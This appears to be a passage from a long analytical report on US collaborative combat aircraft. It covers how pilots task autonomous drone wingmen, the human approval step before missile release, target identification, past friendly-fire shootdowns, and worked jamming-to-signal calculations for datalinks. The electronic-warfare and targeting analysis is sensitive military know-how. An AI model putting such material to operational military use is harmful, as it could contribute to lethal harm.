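The best public example of an order to defend a patrol area comes from the US Navy, which has its own CCA plans. On December 11, 2025, Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, small jets that the Navy normally uses as targets, over a sea range off Point Mugu, California. According to the Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, engineers linked the jets to a simulation containing a virtual F/A-18 and two simulated enemies. The virtual F/A-18 led the mission and directed the jets to defend certain patrol locations. When the simulated enemies tried to enter those areas, the jets responded in line with their orders. Shield AI says the jets coordinated their manoeuvres. Neither organisation mentions weapons or approval to use them.

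A Navy official called this the first flight of its kind "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". Radio reaches much farther than an operator can see a small jet, so the operator may still have been in radio contact.

The table shows how an Air Force CCA might carry out the same order, and how much of each step is on the public record.

| Step | What happens | Documented or inferred |
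| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | The pilot marks an area on the tablet and sends it to the CCA | Documented that F-22 pilots can send high-level orders; the content of the message is inferred |
| Route | The software picks a path to the area and a pattern to fly inside it | Documented in outline, since Sidekick and Hivemind both fly the aircraft from such orders |
| Spacing | Several CCA divide the area between them | Documented that aircraft coordinate; how far apart they fly, and why, is inferred |
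| Sensors | The software chooses where to search and when to switch on a radar | Inferred |
| Response | An intruder appears and the CCA move to meet it | Documented in the Navy test, against simulated aircraft |
| Firing position | The software finds the place from which a missile would have a good chance | The Air Force says a CCA can run the firing sequence; the method is inferred |
| Request | The CCA asks the pilot for release consent and waits | Inferred from the Air Force's promise |
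| Release | Approval arrives and the CCA fires | Documented in the 2026 live-fire tests, where an operator tasked the Fury |

The message can be very short. Four corners of an area, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time come to twelve numbers. A crew flying a Reaper by hand has to keep sending control inputs, but a pilot could send those twelve numbers once and then send nothing more for half an hour. The software does the work in the meantime, so a shorter message leaves more of the tactics to it.

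A short order leaves some tactical choices open, such as how to use sensors. Radar works at long range, but an enemy with the right receiver can detect its transmissions from even farther away. The software might have one CCA transmit while another stays silent and listens, or keep every radar off until an infrared sensor detects something. Each choice affects what the pilot will see later and which aircraft the enemy notices first. Air forces commonly treat a fighter that points its targeting radar at them as a threat, so some of these choices could escalate a tense encounter before anyone fires. A CCA could do this without breaking any of the published promises, which cover weapons.

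The software chooses a firing position based on how missiles fly. A missile such as the AIM-120 burns its fuel early and coasts for much of the way. It goes further if the launching aircraft is high and fast, and its range is much longer against an approaching target than against one flying away. Computers in crewed fighters already show the pilot when a target is in range. A CCA's mission autonomy can also fly the aircraft into a firing position, repeating the calculation many times a second and manoeuvring to improve the odds of a hit.

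Then the CCA has to wait for the pilot's approval, if the Air Force means what it says about release decisions. The point at which it asks for that approval is not public. If the request comes before the CCA turns toward the intruder, the pilot has time to think, but the position, the range and perhaps the intruder's behaviour will have changed by the time of the shot. If it comes once the CCA is in firing position, the pilot approves something much closer to what will happen, but has to decide quickly. Two jets flying toward each other at the Fury's top speed close at 21 miles a minute, as worked out earlier, so they get three and a half miles nearer if the pilot thinks for ten seconds.

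By the time the pilot receives the later request, the software has also chosen which intruder to approach first, from which side and with which CCA. The pilot can refuse, but will then probably lose the position as well as the shot.

### What an F-22 pilot has tried

The October 2026 flight was the first public case of a fighter pilot giving such orders to a real CCA from the air. The F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, according to Executive Gov. The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the simulated combat tasks or the autonomy software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tasks included a simulated shot or, if so, whether the software requested the pilot's approval first.

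Shield AI said in November that Hivemind had carried out the pilot's directives, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. This is the company's account of its own product, though inventing it would be risky while competing for the Air Force's business.

F-22 pilots had practised this before with a different drone. Smith reports in *Lockheed Demonstrates F-22 Control of Airborne Drone* that a pilot at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used a cockpit interface to send tasks to an uncrewed aircraft in real time and direct it through a set mission. The October flight added a real CCA and, if Shield AI is right, one of the products competing to fly the fleet.

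On October 26 several CCA flew together under Hivemind. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that they carried out tactics against air targets beyond visual range. Shield AI did not give the number of aircraft or their type, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which summarises a Defense News article. The number matters a lot because two aircraft have one pairwise relationship to manage, while eight, the most planners have discussed for each fighter, have 28.

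No public test has yet shown a pilot in a fighter giving an order that ends with a CCA firing a missile. The two steps have only worked separately. Anduril credited its own software, Lattice, with taking in the target track for the Fury's missile shot in July, and Shield AI credits Hivemind with following the F-22 pilot's orders in October. Connecting the two steps may be fairly routine engineering, but the request for approval belongs between them.

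### From dogfights to distant fights

Some of the best evidence about AI in air combat comes from aircraft with pilots aboard. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has modified so that software can fly it and test pilots can take over. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 under a programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI systems as routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, with combat beyond visual range as the next step.

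The X-62A has since made a little progress toward that step. With AI at the controls, it used an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38, a two-seat training jet. This is closer to the early part of a real engagement than the Fury's shot at a digital target, because the T-38 was a real aircraft giving off heat. Infrared sensors transmit nothing, so they don't reveal their aircraft's position. They measure direction well but distance poorly, so the intercepting aircraft may have to manoeuvre to work out how far away the target is. A CCA that could intercept aircraft this way would need less help from the pilot's sensors, and so would rely less on the datalink.

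An intercept demands less of the software than an attack, because the software can find a T-38 on a test range and fly up to it without deciding whether the T-38 is hostile. The X-62A also has test pilots on board, a safeguard that no CCA will have. If the software does something alarming, a pilot can take the controls without relying on a radio link that could be jammed.

Combat beyond visual range is harder for AI than dogfighting. In a dogfight the other aircraft is close and in view, and a bad turn has consequences within seconds. Beyond visual range, each side sees only fragments of what the other is doing and may be looking at false targets created by a jammer. A missile can take a minute or more to arrive, so the software has to act long before it learns whether its last decision was good. Much of this software also learns in simulation, and it will learn the wrong lessons if the simulated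 radars and missiles behave more predictably than real ones. DARPA's programme for such fights, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, works on this modelling problem as well as on tactics.

Shield AI's October 26 flight suggests that the companies have started on distant combat too. But "tactics" could mean either that the CCA reacted to an opponent trying to deceive them, or that they flew the right patterns against targets whose positions they already knew. The second would be useful progress, but much easier to achieve.

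### How much of the barrier is technical

Once someone has found and identified a target, very little technical difficulty prevents a CCA from firing without a person's command. When the Fury fired its missile in July, the operator's instruction at some point became an electrical signal to the launcher. Software that can send that signal after receiving a message could, with different code, send it without one. The Air Force would not need a new sensor or missile. The main barrier is a rule, presumably in the CCA's software or its crew's orders.

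Designers can make such a rule harder to remove by requiring each approval to carry a code that only the operator's equipment can generate. The weapons computer would check the code before powering the launcher, so the mission software could not produce a valid approval by itself, even if it malfunctioned or somebody changed it. Commanders could still have the rule removed, but that would require altering the weapons computer as well as the mission software, which would be hard to do by accident.

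The public tests offer almost no evidence about whether the software can identify targets. The intruders in the Navy test were simulated, as was the Fury's target. No published account of these trials describes software having to tell an enemy fighter from a friendly one or from an airliner with a broken transponder. The Air Force may have tested this in classified trials. Without those results, outsiders have no good reason to believe that a CCA could reliably identify targets on its own in a crowded sky, and Bradley's claim about intent and a dark datalink doesn't give them one.

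This technical barrier limits how well a CCA can choose its targets, but it does not stop the CCA from firing. A commander willing to treat everything inside a certain block of sky as hostile needs hardly any identification, only a way to tell whether an aircraft is inside the block. The software in the Navy test already responded to aircraft that entered a defended area. How much identification a CCA needs therefore depends on who else is likely to be there. Airliners would probably avoid the Taiwan Strait during a war, but damaged American and Taiwanese aircraft with dead radios would still fly through it on their way home.

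## What a pilot must know before approving a shot

If the software on a CCA cannot reliably tell an enemy fighter from a damaged friendly one, the pilot who approves the shot has to. The Air Force promises that a person will decide, but a person can decide with very little information. A pilot who presses "approve" because a red symbol has appeared sends the CCA the same message as one who first checks the evidence behind the symbol.

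A rough test can show whether a pilot used judgement or just pressed a button. If the contact had been an airliner, or a friendly jet with a dead radio, would the pilot have seen anything different in time to refuse the shot? If not, the approval only settled who would be blamed and did nothing to protect that aircraft.

To pass that test, a pilot needs at least four things:

- The target's identity, and how somebody established it. "Hostile" is a conclusion, and the pilot needs some idea of the evidence for it.
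- The position of friendly and civilian aircraft. A missile like the AIM-120 searches with its own radar at the end of its flight, and it may find the wrong aircraft.
- The reason for the shot. An enemy attacking a tanker and an enemy flying home are both hostile, but a commander's rules may allow a shot only at the first.
- Time to refuse, which includes time to notice that something is odd.

*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) similarly calls for CCA operators to understand the situation, be able to scrutinise the machine's choice of target, and understand how the targeting system works. The last requirement matters because a pilot who doesn't know that the software treats silence as a sign of hostility can't judge how far to trust its "hostile" label.

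### Identifying an aircraft nobody can see

Beyond visual range, the usual first step is to send a coded radio query using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which a transponder on the other aircraft answers. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need the codes to fake it. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friend's transponder may have failed or a jammer may have drowned out its reply. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted mode then in use had "performed very poorly", a problem that training exercises had already shown. The US military has since adopted a newer mode, but a missing reply is still just as ambiguous.

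Radar can sometimes reveal an aircraft's type. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine leave a ripple in the echo, which a computer compares with a library of known engines. The method works best when the radar beam points into the engine, so it may stop working when the target turns. It also can't show who owns the aircraft. The US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft, for example, is a modified Boeing 737, and its engines look much like an airliner's.

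A fighter can also detect the target's transmissions and match them to a known type of radar. But this doesn't work if the target's radar is off, and a decoy can transmit a copy of another radar's signal. Like an infrared sensor, the receiver measures distance poorly, so it may attribute the right radar to the wrong aircraft on the same bearing. Hayhurst and colleagues expect deliberate deception here, and cite the Chinese strategists' principle "hide the real and inject the false".

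Flight behaviour helps a little in identifying an aircraft. One cruising steadily along a published route is probably an airliner, but a jet flying fast toward American forces may be an enemy attacking or a friendly aircraft returning.

The remaining evidence comes from other units. A ship or radar aircraft that has tracked a contact since it took off from a Chinese airfield has excellent evidence of its identity, which a CCA arriving later could not gather. To use that evidence, the software has to match the other unit's track with the CCA's. If it matches the wrong pair, it puts the "hostile" label on an innocent aircraft.

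Combining sources helps only if they go wrong for different reasons. If two independent checks each mistake a friend for an enemy once in 100 times, both will make that mistake together once in 10,000 times. The second check adds almost nothing if both rely on the same broken transponder. Several CCA running the same software could therefore all agree on a wrong identification.

### A label without its evidence

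Jamming can slow a datalink without cutting it, and a slow link is better suited to short messages. A target's position, altitude, course and speed, with a time and an identity label, fit into roughly 100 bits, about three of which are for the label. An uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel infrared image takes about 2.5 million bits.

The capacity of the CCA links is not public, but if jamming reduced a link to 1,000 bits a second, the track report would arrive in a tenth of a second. The image would take 41 minutes, or about two minutes if the software compressed it to a twentieth of its size. In two minutes, two jets flying toward each other at the Fury's top speed get 42 miles closer.

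When datalinks are jammed, the pilot may still see a hostile symbol and a request to fire, and the approval may still reach the CCA. But the pilot knows much less about the shot being approved.

| What the pilot needs | What a short track report can carry | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | A label such as "hostile" | Which checks produced the label, and whether any disagreed |
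| Other aircraft | The tracks of those the CCA knows about | Friendly aircraft that have gone silent |
| Reason for the shot | The target's course and speed | Why the software chose this target |
| Time to refuse | The time of the last measurement | Whether a correction is on its way |

Engineers could restore part of this information with perhaps twenty extra bits. One bit could record whether the target answered an IFF query, another whether its radar echo matched an enemy type, and a few more how old each result is. A pilot could then see when a target was labeled "hostile" only because it had not answered the IFF query. The pilot still couldn't check the infrared image, but limited bandwidth is a poor reason to send only the label.

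### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Humans were involved in both decisions to fire.

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. An IFF query got no reply, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

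The symbol appeared because the Patriot computer used very broad criteria, meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from anywhere in the world, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as it began its descent. The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the factors the system used to classify a missile as hostile, so when the crew considered the missing reply, they were partly counting the same evidence twice.

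There were innocent explanations for the Tornado's lack of an IFF response. The British board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all the coalition aircraft used.

The crew also had a limited link to their headquarters. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the aircraft's path would soon have stopped fitting the criteria. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system, and their practice had not focused on spotting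 false alarms.

US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and blamed the misidentification on the transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder. The British explanation is more convincing, because a system that destroys a friendly aircraft after one transponder fails has too few other safeguards. Both accounts agree that the crew followed the rules. Requiring a human decision would not have saved the Tornado, because a person had decided to fire.

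The other shootdown, on April 2, involved more people and more apparent confirmation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a Patriot battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery did too. The three groups clearly treated their agreement as proof, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The pilot, Lt. Nathan White, was killed. The published summary does not include the reason for the mistake, so outsiders can't tell whether the groups shared one bad input or made separate errors.

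The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a system that wrongly flagged only one friendly sortie in every 1,000 would raise 41 false alarms for nine real missiles, so a crew that trusted every alarm would usually be wrong. Patriot's actual error rate was far lower. The board described Patriot's operating method as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

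### How far this applies to a fighter pilot

The pilot has some advantages over the Patriot crew. The crew thought a missile was about to hit them, whereas a pilot who holds fire may lose only a CCA. The pilot can also turn to get a better look with the fighter's own sensors, if the target is within their range. And in a war over Taiwan, a much larger share of unidentified aircraft would be hostile, so alarms would more often be correct. But a friendly jet returning without a radio would still be in much the same position as the Tornado.

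An F-22 pilot is worse off in other ways. The pilot must judge the evidence while flying the aircraft and watching for threats, and has no crewmate to object.

Fighter pilots also make this kind of mistake when no Patriot computer is involved. In 1994, US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, according to the congressional audit office, GAO (1997). In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six aviators survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to mistaken fire by Kuwaiti air defences. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blame at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The investigation was still open at the time, so this is a weak example until investigators publish their findings.

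A naval case from December 2024 is closer to the CCA problem in one respect, because it involved a failing datalink. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network ships and fighters use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had marked the two jets as "unknown".

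The sailors on watch didn't know that their IFF system was not working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They could easily have taken a missing friendly reply as a sign that the aircraft was not friendly, when the fault was in their own equipment. The Navy's investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the "totality of information" available to him. He therefore had access to some of the information he needed, but he and his team failed to put it together in time.

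U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge the mistake strongly enough, even though the ship had a room full of people who could have done so.

In these cases, the error happened when someone took silence as a sign of hostility, trusted a label and had a poor picture of who else was in the air. The cases don't give an error rate for pilots directing CCA, but I see no obvious reason why being in a cockpit would prevent the same error.

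### Would pilots trust the software too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Hayhurst and colleagues attribute the Patriot shootdowns partly to this bias. They argue that excessive trust turned a system with a human in the loop into a fully autonomous weapon in practice.

That may be right, but the Tornado inquiry doesn't prove it. The crew had little evidence against the symbol, so a more sceptical crew with the same screen and the same minute to decide might have fired too. Training crews to be less trusting would not have helped much unless they also had other information to check the symbol against.

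An experiment could separate the two explanations. Pilots would work through the same simulated engagements, a few with wrong labels. Half the pilots would see only the label, and the other half would also see the evidence. If both groups approved the wrong shots equally often, trust would be the main problem. If the second group refused many more of them, the main problem would be missing evidence.

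*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is a case study of how people's trust in an autonomous aircraft rises and falls during flight tests under normal operations. It shows that trust changes with experience, but it doesn't measure how often people approve a mistaken attack.

The Air Force could supply better numbers, but according to Chip.pl's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026), it has not released the link delay or the number of pilot interventions in the October test with an F-22 and a Fury. Even if released, the number of interventions would be hard to interpret alone, because a pilot who never overruled the software may have been complacent, or the software may have made no mistakes.

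Former Air Force Secretary Kendall said in July 2026 that simulations and exercises would be key to building operators' trust in CCA (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Simulations are a good place to build that trust if they include plenty of wrong labels. The Patriot crews already had enough trust in their system but needed practice at recognising when it was wrong.

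### Cropsey's warning and his remedy

On December 1, 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that the service could "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything. He was talking partly about CCA. Trevithick reports that Cropsey described a system that gathers data from every available sensor, interprets it and shows the person responsible for lethal decisions where to point and what to shoot.

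In the same remarks, he proposed making the choice in battle simple for the pilot, like turning on a phone, which is extremely complex inside but comes on at a touch. He said the Air Force has more work to do if the choice does not become "a largely intuitive decision".

Cropsey is right that more data can leave a pilot worse off. A fact on the fourth page of a tablet is little use to a pilot with ten seconds to decide. Either the pilot or the software has to filter the data, and the software can do it much faster.

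The phone comparison fails when the device gets something wrong, because a phone's owner can see and close the wrong app at once, while a pilot who approves the wrong target may not learn of the mistake until the missile hits. The Patriot crew's choice was already simple, with one symbol, one threat and about a minute to act, and their display had removed the complications that might have saved the Tornado.

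A better display could show a confident identification in one line and add a prominent second line when sensors disagree, data is stale or an IFF query goes unanswered. The extra line would slow some pilots down, as intended.

Hayhurst and colleagues also worry that tablet screens are too small to show the data, and suggest connecting pilots' brains directly to the aircraft. Even if that worked, it would not help when the link from the CCA carries only a label.

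Pilots can learn more about the software after they land. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has given the Air Force's experimental CCA unit a prototype called ARCADE, which lets pilots query a CCA's mission data during the debrief as they would question a human pilot. Over many flights, this could teach them when to doubt a label, though it comes too late to help them decide on the shots they are reviewing.

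If pilots refuse every shot until the evidence arrives, an enemy can stop a CCA from firing its missiles just by slowing the link. Commanders who notice this will be tempted to let pilots approve shots on the label alone. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as AI speeds up combat, people may come to see the human as a bottleneck.

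## How jamming weakens or cuts the link

Jamming blocks a pilot's order when the jammer's signal is too strong relative to the pilot's at the CCA's antenna. The signals' relative strength depends on each transmitter's power, its distance from the CCA and the direction its signal comes from.

### A worked example

Engineers compare the two signals with the jamming-to-signal ratio:

$J/S = (P_J/P_S) \times (d_S/d_J)^2 \times (G_J/G_S)$

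J stands for the jammer and S for the pilot's signal. P is effective power, the transmitter's output multiplied by how well its antenna concentrates that output toward the receiver. The distance from the transmitter to the receiver is d, and G is how well the receiving antenna picks up signals from the transmitter's direction. The formula squares the distances because radio waves spread out as they travel, so a signal from twice as far away arrives at a quarter of the strength.

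The results are usually in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten, so 20 dB is a ratio of 100 and 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000.

Suppose a fighter transmits with an effective power of 100 watts from 30 km (about 19 miles) away, and a jammer transmits with 100 kilowatts from 300 km. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The jammer is 1,000 times more powerful, which adds 30 dB, but it is also ten times farther away, which subtracts 20 dB. An antenna that receives equally well from all directions therefore picks up the jammer's signal 10 dB more strongly than the fighter's.

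If the CCA has a directional antenna that points at the fighter and weakens signals from the jammer's direction by 25 dB, the pilot's signal is 15 dB stronger than the jammer's, or about 30 times as powerful.

In the third case, the fighter is 150 km away and the jammer is 100 km away in the same direction. The antenna no longer helps because it favours both signals equally. The jammer's signal arrives 2,250 times as strong as the pilot's (about 33 dB). The transmitters are the same in all three cases, so the differences in the results come from distance and geometry.

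A radio can sometimes get a message through even when the jammer is more powerful. It sends the message slowly and spreads it over a wide band of frequencies in a pattern shared only with the intended receiver. The receiver uses the pattern to recombine the message, while the jammer's power stays spread out. Sending the message more slowly lets it withstand more jamming.

Suppose the link spreads each message over 10 MHz, and the receiver needs the signal to be ten times stronger than the interference after it recombines the spread signal. If the jammer is 10 dB stronger than the incoming signal, the link could carry up to 100,000 bits a second, but at 33 dB stronger it could carry only about 440. A 100-bit track report would still arrive in a quarter of a second, but an infrared image compressed to 125,000 bits would take nearly five minutes.

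This estimate is generous because it assumes that the designers gave the link such a slow setting, that the jammer can't learn the pattern, and that the jammer's signal doesn't overload the receiver.

### The reply is harder to protect than the order

The positions of the aircraft may make this worse. In the likely layout near Taiwan, the CCA flies west of the fighter, between it and jammers on the mainland. The fighter therefore has to point its antenna toward the jammers to reach the CCA, while the CCA's antenna points back at the fighter, away from the jammers.

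With the same invented transmitters, if the CCA is 50 km ahead of the fighter and the jammer is 200 km beyond the CCA, the pilot's orders reach the CCA 7 dB stronger than the jamming because of the directional antenna. If the CCA's radio is as powerful as the fighter's, its replies reach the fighter 16 dB weaker than the jamming, because the CCA and the jammer are in the same direction and the fighter's antenna can't separate their signals.

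So approvals, which are already much shorter than the evidence, also travel in the direction that is easier to protect. This is an inference from geometry, and it would change if a ship or aircraft carried a jammer to the east. The pilot and the jammer might then be in the same direction from the CCA, as in the bad position from the first example.

### Over the horizon

Most military datalinks between aircraft also need a clear line of sight. Because the earth curves, two aircraft lose contact beyond the radio horizon, which in kilometres is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of their heights in metres. Two aircraft at 10,000 m can stay in contact at most about 820 km (510 miles) apart. A weak transmitter or a strong jammer can cut the link at a much shorter distance.

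An antenna 30 m above the ground can reach an aircraft at 10,000 m only within about 435 km. An operator at Kadena therefore couldn't directly reach a CCA over the middle of the Taiwan Strait, however powerful the transmitter.

The horizon also limits jammers. If the CCA dropped to 100 m, a jammer on a 30 m mast would have no line of sight to it beyond about 64 km, while a fighter at 10,000 m could still reach it from 450 km. But at that height the CCA would burn more fuel, see less with its own radar and give its missiles a shorter range. Flying low would also fail against a jammer on an aircraft.

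The operator's order can take three kinds of path:

| Path | Reach | Travel time | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighter to CCA | Up to about 820 km with both at 10,000 m | Under 3 thousandths of a second | The jammer may be closer than the fighter, or in line with it |
| Through a relay aircraft | Up to about 1,640 km with all three at 10,000 m | Slightly more, plus processing in the relay | Both hops have to work, and the relay has to survive |
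| Through a satellite | Anywhere the satellites cover | About a quarter of a second through a high, geostationary satellite; far less through a low one | The signal arrives weak, and an enemy can jam the satellite's receiver as well as the CCA's |

A CCA can point its antenna up at a satellite, and a jammer on the ground can't easily get in line with that signal. But the satellite's signal loses a lot of strength over the distance. If a satellite 1,000 km away had ten times the fighter's effective power, the signal from the jammer in the first example, 300 km away, would arrive about 30 dB stronger than the satellite's. An antenna that rejected the jamming by 25 dB would still leave it about 5 dB stronger, so the link would need some spreading.

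### Which links the public record confirms

The Air Force has not named the datalink that Collaborative Combat Aircraft would use in combat. TWZ's informed guess is that it will be the F-22's Inter-Flight Data Link. Most of the detail about radios comes from tests with other drones.

The closest test to the real arrangement was the October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot directed Fury. Libertad Digital's *El futuro del combate aéreo pasa una prueba fundamental* (2026), citing Air & Space Forces, reports that the two aircraft met in the air and that the pilot sent an updated mission plan over an unnamed tactical datalink. The demonstration lasted several hours. If the aircraft stayed near each other after meeting, the radio link was fairly easy to maintain.

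A year earlier, an F-22 had commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics jet that often stands in for a CCA in tests. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) reports that the test used L3Harris's BANSHEE datalinks and Pantera software-defined radios, with one radio in each aircraft. The companies paid for the test themselves to show "the art of the possible", so it is evidence that an F-22 can command an uncrewed jet with this equipment, but very weak evidence that the Air Force will buy it. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes another exercise with the two aircraft types, at Edwards, but identifies the link only as "the tactical data link".

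In May 2026, a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics and U.S. Air Force demonstrate F-35 Lightning II control* reports that the link ran through a network of satellites in low orbit. The pilot could also have the drone pass on ADS-B tracks, the positions that airliners and many other aircraft broadcast. These tracks would help a pilot judge whether a contact is civilian, as long as the airliner's equipment is working and the link has the capacity to carry them.

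FlightGlobal reports that the Marine Corps has put Link 16 on its prototype XQ-58A Valkyrie drone. This confirms Link 16 on a CCA prototype, but one that belongs to another service.

None of these accounts mentions anyone jamming the operator's link during the test.

### Five ways to lose touch

For a CCA waiting for approval, at least five situations could count as some kind of lost link, and they call for different responses. The term "lost link" obscures these differences because it suggests that contact is either there or gone.

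In a total loss of the link, no message gets through in either direction. The cause could be jamming, a broken radio, the horizon blocking the signal, or the destruction of the fighter. If the CCA's receiver picks up high noise on the link's frequencies, that suggests jamming, while normal noise and no signal suggest one of the other causes.

Intermittent contact is harder to design for. If the pilot sends an approval once a second and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of arriving, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one copy arrives within thirty seconds. But the pilot won't know when, because the CCA's acknowledgement has to get through the same jamming. If no acknowledgement comes, the pilot can't tell whether the approval never arrived or the CCA received it and is about to fire a missile. An order to cancel may take another half minute to arrive.

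More acknowledgements don't remove this problem, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. Designers can only choose whether the CCA errs by firing after the pilot has given up on the shot or by holding fire when the pilot expects a launch.

Delay causes problems even when every message arrives. A jammed link may have to repeat each message several times, and relays add more delay. An approval can go out of date within a minute, so it should include the time the pilot gave it, which lets the CCA reject old approvals.

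False messages could be more dangerous than lost ones, because a forged approval might lead the CCA to fire at a target that no American had chosen. Secret codes make forgery very difficult, but an enemy could also record a genuine approval and retransmit it later without being able to read it. Numbering each message and rejecting repeats would prevent this, though neither the codes nor the numbering would stop ordinary jamming.

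Hayhurst and colleagues worry that future quantum computers will break the public-key codes that now protect military data, and they recommend replacing those codes. They also warn that an enemy can deceive the CCA's sensors, and then even a secure datalink would give the pilot false information.

Finally, the pilot may stop transmitting on purpose, because radio signals can reveal the fighter's position and cost a stealthy aircraft much of its advantage. To the CCA, this silence looks much like the loss of the fighter. Pilots could reduce the ambiguity by setting a transmission schedule before the flight, such as a short burst every two minutes, so that a missed burst would suggest a problem. The pilot can also keep receiving without revealing the fighter's position, and can break the silence to stop a shot, which is impossible under total jamming.

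If a designer treated all five as "no contact", the aircraft would respond the same way to a quiet pilot and a dead one. A CCA test pilot notes in War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises* that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of pre-approved actions when they lose contact. Somebody still has to define when contact counts as lost.

### What China is likely to do

American analysts expect China to make a serious effort to disrupt radio links. Andrew Metrick, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told a 2023 conference that China and Russia believe they must disrupt the American ability to fight as a network. *Military must train to fight when communications break down* (Losey, 2023) quotes him as adding that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail". Matt Farmer, an Army doctrine analyst on the same panel, expected degraded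 communications for the next five to seven years, or until about 2030, a period that includes the arrival of the first CCA.

Metrick limited his prediction to "in places," and the calculation above gives a reason for his caution. A jammer that cuts one CCA's link may barely affect another CCA that is closer to its pilot or has a better-placed antenna.

Hayhurst and colleagues, in an article published through a Pentagon-sponsored research centre, say Chinese strategists want to dominate the radio spectrum. They also argue that Chinese equipment has been improving faster than the Americans can reprogram theirs in response, which in the past could take months. If they are right, a link that resists today's jammers might not resist next year's. This is one argument for software-defined radios, because engineers can change the signal without replacing the hardware.

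China also has the J-16D, a two-seat fighter adapted for jamming. Because it is airborne, it has line of sight beyond a ground jammer's horizon and can move into line with an American fighter.

These assessments are good evidence that China intends to attack communications, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular CCA link would survive. That depends on the power, frequencies and positions of Chinese jammers and on the design of the American link. The assessments include none of the numbers required for the formula, and both countries have strong reasons to keep them secret.

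### Ways to keep a person in contact

The most direct remedy is to fly the fighter closer to the CCA. Cutting the distance from 150 km to 15 km strengthens the signal by 20 dB. In the worst case of the worked example, the jammer would then be about 13 dB stronger than the signal instead of 33 dB, and the slow, spread-out link could carry roughly 44,000 bits a second. But at 15 km the pilot is in nearly the same danger as the CCA, which removes a main reason for sending the CCA ahead. One fighter also can't stay close to several CCA spread across a wide area.

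Raising the transmitter's power tenfold gains 10 dB without moving any aircraft. It also lets an enemy with the same receiver detect the fighter from about three times as far away.

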